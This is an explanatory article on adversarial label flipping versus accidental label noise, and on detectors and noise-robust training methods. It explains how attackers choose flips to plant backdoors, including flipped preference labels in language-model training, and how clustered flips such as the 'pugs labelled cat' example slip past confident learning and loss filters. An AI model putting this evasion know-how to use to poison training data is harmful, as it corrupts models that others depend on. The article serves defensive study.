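# Label-noise detection and noise-robust training against adversarial label flipping

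## How does deliberate label flipping differ from ordinary label noise?

Image classifiers, spam filters and many similar systems learn from a labelled training set, a collection of examples that each pair an input (a photograph, an email) with a label, the answer the model should learn to give (dog, cat, spam). Label noise means wrong labels in that set, whatever the cause. Label flipping is deliberate label noise. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, defines it as a form of data poisoning in which the attacker can change only the training labels.

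Accidental label errors are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets, had people check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Estimates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of doodles.

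CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose that 1,500 of the labels are wrong. That is an unremarkable error rate of 3%. The attacker in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) also flips 1,500 labels. A dataset owner who knew only the number of wrong labels could not tell whether the errors were deliberate.

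### Four models of wrong labels

Write Y for the true class of an image, Ỹ for the label it carries, and K for the number of classes. The transition matrix T is the table of probabilities that an example of true class i carries label j:

T_ij = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i)

The simplest model is uniform noise. A label is wrong with probability ε, and all the wrong classes are equally likely:

T_ii = 1 − ε, and T_ij = ε / (K − 1) for every j other than i

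With ε = 0.03 and ten classes, about 150 of each class's 5,000 images are mislabeled, with about 17 going to each of the other nine classes. A dog image is as likely to be labeled "ship" as "cat". People don't make mistakes like that, but the model is easy to simulate and prove things about.

Class-dependent noise lets the entries of T differ, so that some confusions are more likely than others. What it keeps is the assumption that the individual image makes no difference:

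P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x) = T_ij for every image x

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, still describe this as the standard assumption in the field. Suppose all 1,500 errors come from annotators who take dogs for cats. Three of the ten classes are enough to show the matrix:

| True class | Labelled dog | Labelled cat | Labelled truck |
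|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mislabelling 30% of the 5,000 dog photographs gives 1,500 wrong labels, so the overall rate is again 3%. Under this model, every dog photograph, sharp or blurred, has the same 30% chance of being labelled "cat".

That is hard to believe of real annotators, who presumably stumble over the blurred ones. Instance-dependent noise allows for it by letting the matrix vary with the image:

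T_ij(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x)

*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that when label noise depends on the individual input as well as its class, the K² constant probabilities of one class being labeled as another become K² functions of the input. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a hundred functions of the whole image replace a hundred numbers.

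Human labeling errors do seem to depend on the image as well as its true class. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. They then sorted the images of each true class into five clusters of similar images and counted the errors in each cluster. If the errors depended only on the true class, their pattern would differ between the five clusters only by chance. The differences were much larger than chance would explain, with a p-value of around 10⁻³⁶.

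In the same study, Wei and colleagues also generated artificial errors with the same transition matrix as the human ones, and trained models on both. On their noisiest set of labels, about 40% of which were wrong, ordinary training reached 77.7% test accuracy with the human errors and about nine points more with the artificial ones. One of the specialised methods they tried, however, did slightly better on the human errors. Two sets of labels with the same matrix can therefore produce quite different models, even without an attacker.

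With an attacker, the probabilities go away. The attacker looks at n examples with correct labels y and picks a new list of labels y′ that solves

maximise G(θ(y′)) subject to: y′ differs from y in at most m places

Here θ(y′) is the model trained on the labels y′, G measures how well that model serves the attacker, and m is the flip budget, which is 1,500 in the CIFAR-10 example. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) set up their attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* as a problem of roughly this form. Evaluating each candidate y′ requires training another model, so an exact solution is infeasible and attackers approximate it.

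Formally, deliberate flips are instance-dependent noise in which every flip probability is 0 or 1. But theories of instance-dependent noise usually need a further condition, which deliberate flips tend to break. For the two-class case, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two flip probabilities to add up to less than one at every input, so that a label always carries some information about the truth. A label that the attacker has decided to flip has a flip probability of one, so the condition fails on exactly the examples the attacker targets.

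### Same rate, same matrix, different images

Dey and Islam counted the flips by class in an attack meant to make a model classify dogs as cats. Of the 1,500 flipped labels, 1,416 were on dog photographs, and 1,499 were changed to "cat". The transition matrix therefore has about 0.28 in the dog-to-cat cell and near zero in every other off-diagonal cell. This is nearly the same as the table above for annotators who confuse dogs and cats.

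Random label noise can match this attack in both its noise rate and every entry of the matrix. To construct such noise, we choose 1,416 of the 5,000 dog images at random, relabel them as the attacker did, and do the same with 84 images from the other classes involved. The two cases then differ only in which images are mislabeled. The number of ways to choose 1,416 dogs from 5,000 has about 1,300 digits. Random noise amounts to choosing one of these sets by chance, while the attacker searches for one that trains the model the attacker wants. No calculation on the matrix alone can separate the two cases, because the matrix doesn't record individual images.

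Not every attack resembles ordinary noise this closely. In another of Dey and Islam's attacks, aimed at turning trucks into deer, 1,297 flips were on trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". The crowd workers in the study by Wei and colleagues confused trucks mainly with automobiles, and animals mainly with other animals. A large truck-to-deer entry should therefore look strange to anyone who managed to estimate the matrix. At this level, how closely an attack can resemble accidental noise depends on which classes the attacker needs to confuse.

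An attacker's choice of which images to mislabel can also leave a pattern. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) plotted several kinds of noise on a toy problem with three classes. Uniform errors were scattered thinly through each class, and instance-dependent errors gathered near the boundaries between classes, where examples are ambiguous. The labels flipped by their own attack sat in clumps far from any boundary. This is one attack with one aim, and others target different examples, but tired annotators would not be expected to confidently mislabel a whole clump of easy examples.

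### Who can change labels, and what for

Jha and colleagues describe two ordinary situations in which an attacker can control the labels but not the data. One is crowdsourcing. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled ImageNet's more than 14 million images, and anyone in the anonymous pool of workers can do such work for a small fee. Honest workers make many mistakes, so a group colluding to mislabel images may not stand out.

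Flipping labels also appears cheap if we count only the price of the labels. Wei and colleagues paid a base rate of three cents for a task of ten images, so 1,500 labels would cost $4.50. But they assigned tasks at random, and an attacker needs particular images. A worker who labels a tenth of the set will see only about a tenth of those images. A flip budget counts the changed labels but not the access needed to change them, so an attacker with a budget of 3% may need to control a much larger share of the labelling.

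The second situation is knowledge distillation, in which a user trains a "student" model on clean images and uses a "teacher" model's predictions as the labels. Whoever built the teacher controls every label. The labels can also be soft, meaning that each is a list of probabilities over the classes, which gives an attacker finer control than flipping labels does.

Language models add a third group, the people who record preferences. A preference label states which of two responses to a prompt an annotator preferred, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on these labels. A flip swaps the winner and the loser. Each label has only one wrong value, so the attacker chooses only which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which come from annotation slips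 and limited expertise, from flips chosen to push the model towards behaviour the attacker has picked in advance. Their earlier paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), distinguishes flipping labels from injecting new comparisons. An attacker who flips labels can only use comparisons already in the dataset.

Control and budget are two parts of what security researchers call a threat model, along with the attacker's knowledge and goals. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing about it, and gray-box in between. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and chooses flips to get past it. The defender in Dey and Islam's study is in roughly the same position as anyone who has bought labels from an unknown supplier, with only the images, their labels, and a public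 image model that has never seen those labels. The defender has no verified clean subset and no warning that an attack took place.

An attacker's least subtle goal is to lower overall accuracy until the model is useless. Vassilev and colleagues class this as availability poisoning and note that simple label flipping may require a large share of the data. The model's owner will also usually notice, since the ordinary performance figures drop.

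A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one input, or a handful, without affecting its other predictions. An attacker who controls labels can do this fairly easily by putting the wanted label on several suitable training examples, so most research on targeted attacks studies the harder case where the attacker can't change labels.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. The model works normally without the trigger, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually add the trigger to some training images and relabel them. Jha and colleagues plant the backdoor by changing only the labels, though the attacker must still be able to add the trigger to an image once the model is in use.

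### Keeping score

Two numbers describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. For a model f and a backdoor that should turn dogs into cats:

clean accuracy = (number of test images x with f(x) = true class of x) / (number of test images)

attack success rate = (number of test dogs x with f(x + trigger) = cat) / (number of test dogs)

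An attacker who wants a working backdoor needs both to be high. The second, the attack success rate, should be compared with the rate for a model trained on clean labels, which may not be zero. Dey and Islam trained such a model, and it classified 6.1% of dog images containing the trigger as cats because it sometimes confuses the two animals. For trucks and deer, the figure was 0.1%. A 6% success rate would therefore mean that the attack failed for dogs and cats but partly succeeded for trucks and deer.

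Other measures describe a label audit, which is any procedure that scores how suspicious each training label is and removes or corrects the most suspicious ones. If an audit of the CIFAR-10 example removes 3,000 labels and 1,200 of them were wrong, its precision (the share of removed labels that were wrong) is 40%, and its recall (the share of all 1,500 wrong labels that it caught) is 80%. Both depend on how many labels the audit removes, so researchers often report a score for the whole ranking of labels by suspicion instead.

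AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of bad labels caught against the share of good labels wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a randomly picked bad label ranks above a randomly picked good one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where random guessing scores only the noise rate, which is 0.03 here.

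AUROC and AUPRC can disagree badly when errors are rare. For example, an audit might rank 2,425 correct labels (5% of the correct ones) as most suspicious, then all 1,500 wrong ones, then everything else. Its AUROC would be high, at 0.95, but its AUPRC would be only about 0.22, and deleting the 1,500 most suspicious labels would remove no wrong ones. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) reports both scores and cites earlier work that finds AUPRC more informative when the thing to detect is rare. Neither score measures how well a model trained on the cleaned data performs.

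### The tools built for accidents

Work on label noise often uses three kinds of tools. Loss-based filtering treats training examples with a high loss, which measures how badly a model's prediction fits the given label, as probably mislabelled. A noise-robust loss leaves the data unchanged and modifies the training loss so that a given kind of label noise does not change which classifier is best. Confident learning finds probable label errors by comparing the given labels with the predicted probabilities of a model that did not train on those examples. Northcutt and colleagues, who used confident learning to search the ten test sets, state that it assumes class-dependent noise. They argue that this is reasonable because a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

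## How does confident learning find wrong labels, and which ones can it miss?

A neural network can memorise its training set, including the wrong labels. If it trains for long enough on a photograph of a dog labelled "cat", it will predict "cat" for that photograph, and its prediction will not reveal the error. Confident learning therefore relies on held-out predictions, which come from a model that was not trained on the example being checked. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, combined these predictions with a way of estimating how many labels are wrong, and released the result as a free software package called cleanlab.

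### From predictions to a list of suspects

Confident learning needs the given labels and, for every example, a predicted probability for each class. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used. To get predictions from a model that hasn't trained on the example, the dataset's owner uses cross-validation. They split the data into parts called folds, train a model on all but one fold, use it to predict class probabilities for the fold left out, and repeat this for each fold. Northcutt and colleagues use four folds.

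In this invented example, a dataset has 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 of cats, and someone has changed the labels of 60 randomly chosen dogs to "cat", so 3% of the labels are wrong. Nine in ten photographs are clear, and the rest are blurred. The held-out model gives the true class a probability of 0.97 for clear photographs and 0.60 for blurred ones.

Confident learning starts by setting a threshold for each class j, which is the average predicted probability of j among the examples that carry the label j:

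t_j = average of p̂_j(x) over all examples x labelled j

The 940 photographs labelled "dog" are all dogs, so t_dog = 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.933. The 1,060 labelled "cat" include the 60 dogs, whose average probability for "cat" is 0.067, which lowers t_cat to 0.884. A separate threshold for each class matters when a model is overconfident about some classes, because the overconfidence also raises those classes' thresholds.

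Confident learning then builds a table of counts, C. An example counts as confidently belonging to class j if its probability for j reaches t_j. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, it counts only for the most probable one, and if it reaches none, it isn't counted.

| Given label | Confidently dog | Confidently cat | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 846 | 0 | 94 |
| Cat | 54 | 900 | 106 |

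The 54 images are clear photographs of dogs labelled "cat". Six more mislabelled dogs are blurred, and their predicted probability of being dogs, 0.60, is below the threshold.

The counts then need calibrating, since they leave some examples out. Confident learning rescales each row to the number of examples that really carry that label, n_i, and divides by the size of the dataset, n. The result estimates the joint distribution, meaning the share of the dataset with given label i and true class j:

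Q̂_ij = (C_ij / Σ_k C_ik) × (n_i / n)

For dogs labelled "cat", this gives (54 / 954) × (1,060 / 2,000) = 0.03, or 60 photographs. The estimate is exactly right, even though the table contains only 54, because blur is equally common among the dogs and the cats.

The last step is to choose which examples to remove. The default rule removes everything in the off-diagonal cells of the count table, which here means the 54 examples counted there. "Prune by class" takes the estimated number of errors for each label and removes that many examples, starting with those whose predicted probability for their own label is lowest. "Prune by noise rate" works cell by cell and removes the examples with the largest gap between the probability of the suspected class and that of the given label. Both pruning rules would remove exactly the 60 mislabelled dogs. A stricter variant removes only the examples that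 both rules pick. Northcutt and colleagues also include a baseline that flags every example whose most probable class differs from its label. In an example this simple, the baseline also finds all 60.

The owner then trains a final model on what remains, with extra weight for classes that lost many examples.

### When the list is exactly right

The method assumes class-dependent noise, and its central theorem gives conditions under which the off-diagonal cells hold all the mislabelled examples and nothing else.

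The simplest version of the guarantee requires "ideal" predicted probabilities, which means that for any example of true class i, the model's probability for label j equals the transition matrix entry T_ij. Each diagonal entry of the matrix must also be the largest in its row and its column. For example, a dog must be more likely to carry the label "dog" than any other label, and the label "dog" must be more likely on a dog than on an example of any other class. Under these conditions, confident learning flags every wrong label and no correct ones, and its estimate of the joint distribution is correct up to rounding.

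The earlier CIFAR-10 table, in which annotators mislabel 30% of 5,000 dogs as cats, meets these conditions. An ideal model gives every dog photograph 0.70 for "dog" and 0.30 for "cat", and every cat photograph 1 for "cat". The threshold is therefore 0.70 for "dog" and about 0.84 for "cat". Every mislabelled dog reaches the "dog" threshold and falls below the "cat" one, so confident learning finds all 1,500 wrong labels.

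Real models do not output ideal probabilities, so Northcutt and colleagues prove a more general version of the result that allows an error in every prediction. An error shared by all the predictions for a class does no harm, since it shifts the class's threshold by the same amount. Errors that vary between examples must follow a uniform distribution over a range too narrow to move a probability across the threshold. The proof also requires that no example reach two thresholds and that each label be more likely on examples of its own class than on examples of any other.

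That can leave little room for error. In the CIFAR-10 table, the ideal probability of "dog" for a dog is 0.70 and the threshold is also 0.70, so a mislabelled dog that scores 0.69 drops out of the count. These conditions are sufficient, and the method can still work reasonably well when they are not met.

For deliberate flips, errors of this kind matter less than the assumption that the model is "ideal", which requires it to give every dog the same probabilities. If a model can distinguish the mislabeled dogs by their appearance, its predictions will be far from ideal, however accurately it predicts the labels.

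### Sixty photographs of one breed

If the 60 mislabelled dogs in the invented example were all the pugs in the dataset instead of a random selection, the noise rate would still be 3%. The transition matrix would also be the same, with 6% of dogs labelled "cat".

With four folds, each model predicts about 15 pugs after training on the other 45, all of which carry the label "cat". It has no pug labelled "dog" to learn from. Suppose that it learns the pattern and treats pugs like any other cats, with a "cat" probability of 0.97 for clear photographs and 0.60 for blurred ones. The "cat" threshold rises to 0.933, and the clear pugs pass it:

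| Given label | Confidently dog | Confidently cat | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 846 | 0 | 94 |
| Cat | 0 | 954 | 106 |

Both off-diagonal cells are zero, and they stay zero after calibration because calibration only multiplies them. The pruning rules therefore remove nothing, and the audit finds no errors in a dataset with 60 wrong labels.

Cross-validation does not help because it hides only the label of the example under test and leaves the labels of similar examples in the training folds. Those labels help the method catch random flips, since a held-out dog resembles many other dogs and most of them are labelled correctly. But if the flips cover a whole group of similar examples, the model learns the same mistake from the training folds. Adding folds makes this slightly worse, because with ten folds each model trains on about 54 mislabelled pugs instead of 45.

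A partial attack can also evade the default rule. Suppose only 12 of the 60 pugs are labelled "cat", and the model has learned this rate exactly, so it gives pugs 0.80 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat". The "dog" threshold is about 0.93. The 12 mislabelled pugs fall below both thresholds and are not counted. The plain baseline would catch them, because "dog" is still the most probable class, and ranking the "cat" photographs by suspicion would put them near the top. Neither method would work if all 60 pugs were labelled "cat".

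Much depends on whether the model learns the pattern. The 45 pugs make up only 3% of the 1,500 training photographs, so a simple model, or one trained briefly, might still classify pugs as dogs. Confident learning would then flag many of them.

Cross-validation would also help if each group were kept within one fold. If all 60 pugs were in the same fold, the model that predicts their labels would have trained only on other breeds and would probably predict "dog". But the owner would have to know to split the data by breed, and an attacker could instead flip all the dogs photographed on grass. Splitting by annotator seems more promising where there are records of who labelled what, because if one worker made all the flips, holding out everything that worker labelled removes all the flips from training. This fails if several colluding workers split the flips between them.

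### What it has found in real data

Confident learning does well on random flips. Northcutt and colleagues flipped CIFAR-10 training labels at random according to randomly generated transition matrices. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the default rule found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged examples and retraining gave a test accuracy of about 91%, compared with about 79% for ordinary training on the noisy labels. When 70% of the labels were wrong, every method they compared did badly.

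Detection of accidental errors in real datasets is harder to measure, because nobody knows where all the errors are. In the 2021 study behind the 3.3% average, Northcutt and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers check the examples that confident learning flagged, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. Five workers saw each example, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. They confirmed 82 of 93 in a set of newsgroup posts, but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10. One false alarm was a photo labeled "airplane" that was taken from inside the cockpit.

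The 3.3% figure is a minimum because only the flagged labels were checked, so it leaves out errors that the algorithm missed. For ImageNet, experts in the same study also reviewed 1,000 images that confident learning had not flagged, and found a problem with the labels of 16%. Over half of these showed objects from two classes, so the given label was incomplete rather than plainly wrong. Only 3.2% of the 1,000 images clearly belonged to a different class. The review raised the estimate of problem labels in ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. On those figures, confident learning had flagged roughly a quarter of them.

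RVL-CDIP is a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés, drawn from the archives of lawsuits against tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every label and found about 10.5% of them wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. They also tested cleanlab on part of the collection, where their review had found 11.8% of labels wrong. Cleanlab estimated that between 2.0% and 6.0% were wrong, and with its default settings it found under a quarter of the wrong labels.

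The likely reason is the pug problem, with no attacker involved. The best published model agrees with 98.8% of the RVL-CDIP test labels. If at least 10% of those labels are wrong, the model must have learned to reproduce almost nine in ten of the wrong ones, on documents it did not train on. Other findings by Larson and Leach suggest how it learned them. About 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which may carry the same wrong label. Most pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and features of these codes alone predict the given label 69% of the time.

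How well confident learning compares with other detectors depends on the test. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) found that most detectors worked better with scores collected during one ordinary training run than with predictions from held-out folds, which require additional training. Confident learning was the main exception. No detector was best in every test. The most reliable one averaged a model's predicted probabilities over the whole of training, then measured how far the given label's average fell below the highest average among the other classes.

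*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares confident learning with an audit that needs only the finished model. Confident learning required four additional training runs, which took about 23 minutes of compute time, while the audit scored 5,000 examples in 14 seconds. When the errors tended to be toward particular wrong classes, the audit separated wrong labels from right ones better than confident learning in every run.

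### Tests without an attacker

Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, built a benchmark for label-error detectors with 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series. It is a useful guide to what the field normally tests, because it collects seven common ways of adding wrong labels to a dataset:

| Noise type | Where the wrong labels come from |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Random flips, with all wrong classes equally likely |
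| Asymmetric | Random flips, always to the next class in the list |
| Class-dependent | Random flips, at rates taken from a trained model's confusions |
| Instance-dependent | Random flips, with a probability that depends on the example's features |
| Dissenting label | Labels from annotators who disagreed with the final label, substituted at random |
| Dissenting worker | The disagreeing labels of one randomly picked annotator, then another |
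| Crowd majority | A combination of the annotators' labels that differs from the final label |

None of these kinds of noise flips labels based on how the flips would affect the trained model. Dissenting-worker noise is the most like an attack because many of the errors come from one person and may share a pattern, but that person was presumably trying to get the labels right. Instance-dependent noise can concentrate errors on certain kinds of example, but it still flips labels by chance. A detector could score perfectly on all seven and still miss all 60 pugs.

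The main experiments used the first four types, with 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels wrong, and confident learning came last of four detectors. This ranking deserves some suspicion because of how Goswami and colleagues scored the detectors. They used a weighted F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for the wrong labels and another for the correct ones, then averages the two, weighted by how common each kind of label is. The best detector on CIFAR-10 got 76.7 out of 100, but an audit that flagged nothing would average about 76 under uniform noise.

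Confident learning's own scores also look odd. With 2% uniform noise and one standard classifier, it scored 17.9 on CIFAR-10, the same score an audit would get by picking one of the ten classes at random for each image and flagging every label that differed. On a two-class set of film reviews it scored 65.0, which also matches random guessing. The classifiers were much better than chance, so the benchmark may have run the method incorrectly, for instance by matching predictions to the wrong examples.

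Other evaluations also leave out flips chosen by an attacker. Pickler and colleagues used uniform noise, flips from each class to one fixed other class, and real annotation errors. The original CIFAR-10 experiments used only random flips. Dey and Islam did test an attacker's flips, and found that confident learning retrieved fewer of the labels that plant a backdoor than its AUROC would suggest.

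## How do loss-based filters and noise-robust losses work?

Confident learning removes suspect labels and then trains a final model on what is left. Loss-based filters and noise-robust losses deal with wrong labels while the model trains. Both start from the training loss, which for most classifiers is cross-entropy:

L(f(x), y) = −log p_y

Here p_y is the probability that the model f gives to the label y. Suppose that, for a clear photograph of a dog, the model gives a probability of 0.97 to "dog" and 0.03 to "cat". The loss is 0.03 if the photograph is labeled "dog" and 3.5 if it is labeled "cat". A loss-based filter would flag the photograph if it were labeled "cat", and a noise-robust loss would reduce its influence on the model.

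### Early learning

The gap between 0.03 and 3.5 closes once the network has memorised the wrong labels, because their losses are then low too. Filters depend on an earlier stage of training, when the network has learned the general pattern but not yet the exceptions.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a small network for one epoch (one pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On data with random labels, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. The researchers concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise individual examples later.

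Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, call the two stages early learning and memorization. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, it first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, then later switched to the wrong labels. They also proved that the same thing happens in a linear classifier separating two clusters of points, so early learning is not unique to deep networks.

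The linear model shows why. Let y_i be 1 if example i carries the label "dog" and 0 if it carries "cat", and let p_i be the model's probability for "dog". Each training step moves the model's weights in the direction

(1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i) x_i

At the start of training, every p_i is about 0.5, so all examples pull on the model with about the same strength. Correctly labelled examples pull it towards the right answer, and mislabelled ones pull it the opposite way. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random, the net pull is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, or 94% of its strength with clean labels. If 40% are wrong, the net pull drops to 20% of that strength but is still towards the right answer.

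As the model improves, mislabelled examples account for a growing share of the gradient. An example the model already fits has y_i − p_i close to zero and contributes very little, while a mislabelled example contributes almost as much as it can. With 3% of labels wrong, the correctly labelled and mislabelled groups contribute equally once the model gives the true class a probability of 0.97. After that, if the data have enough dimensions, the model can use peculiarities of each mislabelled example to fit its wrong label without disturbing the fit to the rest.

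All this relies on the errors being scattered. When all 60 pugs in the earlier example are labelled "cat", there are no correctly labelled pugs to counteract the error, so the network can learn the wrong label early. A small group has only a weak effect on training at first, which may leave a few epochs in which a filter could catch the flips. A larger or more distinctive group would leave less time. The clustered attack by Zhang and colleagues left none. After five epochs, the wrong labels had lower losses than the correct ones, whereas a filter needs them to have higher losses.

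### Two filters

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks side by side. At each step, both networks compute the loss on the same small batch of examples. Each picks out the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network trains on those. The share that they keep in epoch t is

R(t) = 1 − τ · min(t / 10, 1)

where τ is the noise rate. The networks train on almost everything at first, when memorisation is not yet a danger, and discard more as it becomes one. With 45% of labels wrong, they keep about 70 examples out of each batch of 128 from the tenth epoch on. With 3% wrong, they would discard about four.

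The method uses two networks because a single network would train on its own selections. If it kept a wrong label, it would fit that label, the loss on that example would fall, and the network would keep the label again. Two networks with different random starts make somewhat different mistakes, so one may filter out a wrong label that the other keeps.

Co-teaching did well on heavy random noise. With uniform noise on half of the CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 74.0% test accuracy, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training. With 45% of each class flipped to the next class in the list, it reached 72.6%, compared with 49.5%. But Han and colleagues gave the method the true noise rate, and accuracy depended heavily on the share of examples discarded. On handwritten digits with the same 45% flips, accuracy was 87.6% when that share equaled the noise rate, 97.9% when it was 1.25 times the noise rate,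 and 69.5% when it was 1.5 times. They left any theoretical guarantee to future work.

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, avoid choosing the share in advance. After a short warm-up on all the data, they fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of the training examples, one for low losses and one for high. The probability that example i belongs to the low-loss curve is

w_i = π₁N₁(ℓ_i) / (π₁N₁(ℓ_i) + π₂N₂(ℓ_i))

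where ℓ_i is the example's loss, N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the low and high curves at that loss, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of examples under each. Examples with w_i of at least 0.5 go into a labelled set. The rest lose their labels but stay in the training data as unlabelled images. As in Co-teaching, there are two networks, and each trains on the other's division of the data.

Training then proceeds as with a partly labelled dataset. In the labelled set, the target for each image is a blend of its given label, with weight w_i, and the network's own prediction, with weight 1 − w_i. For an unlabelled image, the target is the average prediction of the two networks. Keeping the images is an advantage over Co-teaching when many labels are wrong. Li and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, which makes about 45% of all labels wrong, since a random label is sometimes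 right. Ordinary training peaked at 79.4% test accuracy and fell to 57.9% by the end as the network memorised the errors. DivideMix finished at 94.4%. A version with only one network finished at 93.3%, so the second network seems to account for little of the gain.

Class-dependent noise caused problems for the filter even without an attacker. When Li and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, such as deer to horse, the network fitted the wrong labels during the warm-up. Most losses were then too close to zero for the mixture to separate. Penalising confident predictions during the warm-up spread the losses out again, and DivideMix finished with 92.1% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for ordinary training. A filter can therefore struggle when wrong labels follow an easily learned pattern, even if the flips are random within each class, as they were here.

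Patel and Sastry (2021) argue in *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* that no single loss threshold suits every class and stage of training, because the losses of correct labels can differ considerably between classes and change a great deal during training. Their filter sets a separate threshold for each class in every batch, keeping an example only if the network gives its label a probability at least one standard deviation above the average for that label. This doesn't require knowing the noise rate, but it still assumes that the network fits correct labels best.

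When that assumption fails, a filter can make an attack worse. Suppose an attacker labels 50 of the 60 pugs "cat" and the network learns that pugs are cats. The ten correctly labelled pugs now have high losses, so Co-teaching would tend to discard them. DivideMix would remove their "dog" labels and train the network towards its own prediction, "cat", giving the attacker's 50 flips the effect of 60. A second network would probably not help, because both networks learn from the same flipped labels.

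Liu and colleagues use early learning without a filter. They add a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones, so if the network classified a mislabelled dog as a dog early in training, it tends to keep doing so. The term therefore protects a mislabelled pug only if the network initially classified it as a dog.

### Losses that uniform noise cannot mislead

Loss-based filters came from observations of how networks train, whereas noise-robust losses are based on a proof. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) gives this proof for any number of classes.

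The risk R(f) of a classifier f is its average loss over all examples with their true labels. The goal of training is to find the classifier with the lowest risk. When the labels are noisy, training can only minimise the noisy risk R_η(f), the average loss measured against those noisy labels. If the same classifier minimises both risks, the noise does no harm, at least with unlimited data.

Ghosh and colleagues call a loss symmetric if, for any image and any classifier, the losses for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C:

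L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), K) = C

With uniform noise at rate η, each of the K − 1 wrong labels has probability η / (K − 1), so

R_η(f) = average of [ (1 − η) L(f(x), y) + (η / (K − 1)) × (sum of L(f(x), j) over all j other than y) ]

Because the loss is symmetric, the sum over the wrong labels is C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this and taking the average gives

R_η(f) = (1 − η) R(f) + (η / (K − 1)) (C − R(f))

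= (1 − ηK / (K − 1)) R(f) + Cη / (K − 1)

The noisy risk is the clean risk multiplied by one constant, plus a second constant. As long as the multiplier is positive, the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. The multiplier is positive when η is below (K − 1) / K, so with ten classes, fewer than 90% of the labels can be wrong.

For a network that outputs probabilities, the absolute error equals 2 − 2p_y. Its sum over ten classes is always 20 − 2 = 18, so it is a symmetric loss. At a noise rate of 40%, the noisy risk is then 0.56 R(f) + 0.8, where R(f) is the clean risk. A classifier with a clean risk of 0.2 has a noisy risk of 0.91, and one with a clean risk of 0.5 has a noisy risk of 1.08, so the better classifier still has the lower risk under noise.

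Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels depends on the model's prediction. With ten classes, the losses add up to 23 if the model gives each class a probability of 0.1, but to 41.5 if it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Training on random wrong labels therefore penalises confident predictions, including correct ones.

Noise makes learning harder even with a symmetric loss, because it shrinks the differences between classifiers. With two classes and a loss that counts errors, C is 1, and the formula becomes η + (1 − 2η) R(f). *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses this to work out how much data a learner needs. At a noise rate of 40%, a 5-percentage-point gap between two classifiers shrinks to 1 point. Since sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, detecting the smaller gap takes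 roughly 25 times as much data.

### Between absolute error and cross-entropy

The proof is about which classifier has the lowest risk. It doesn't show that training will find that classifier, and training with absolute error often doesn't.

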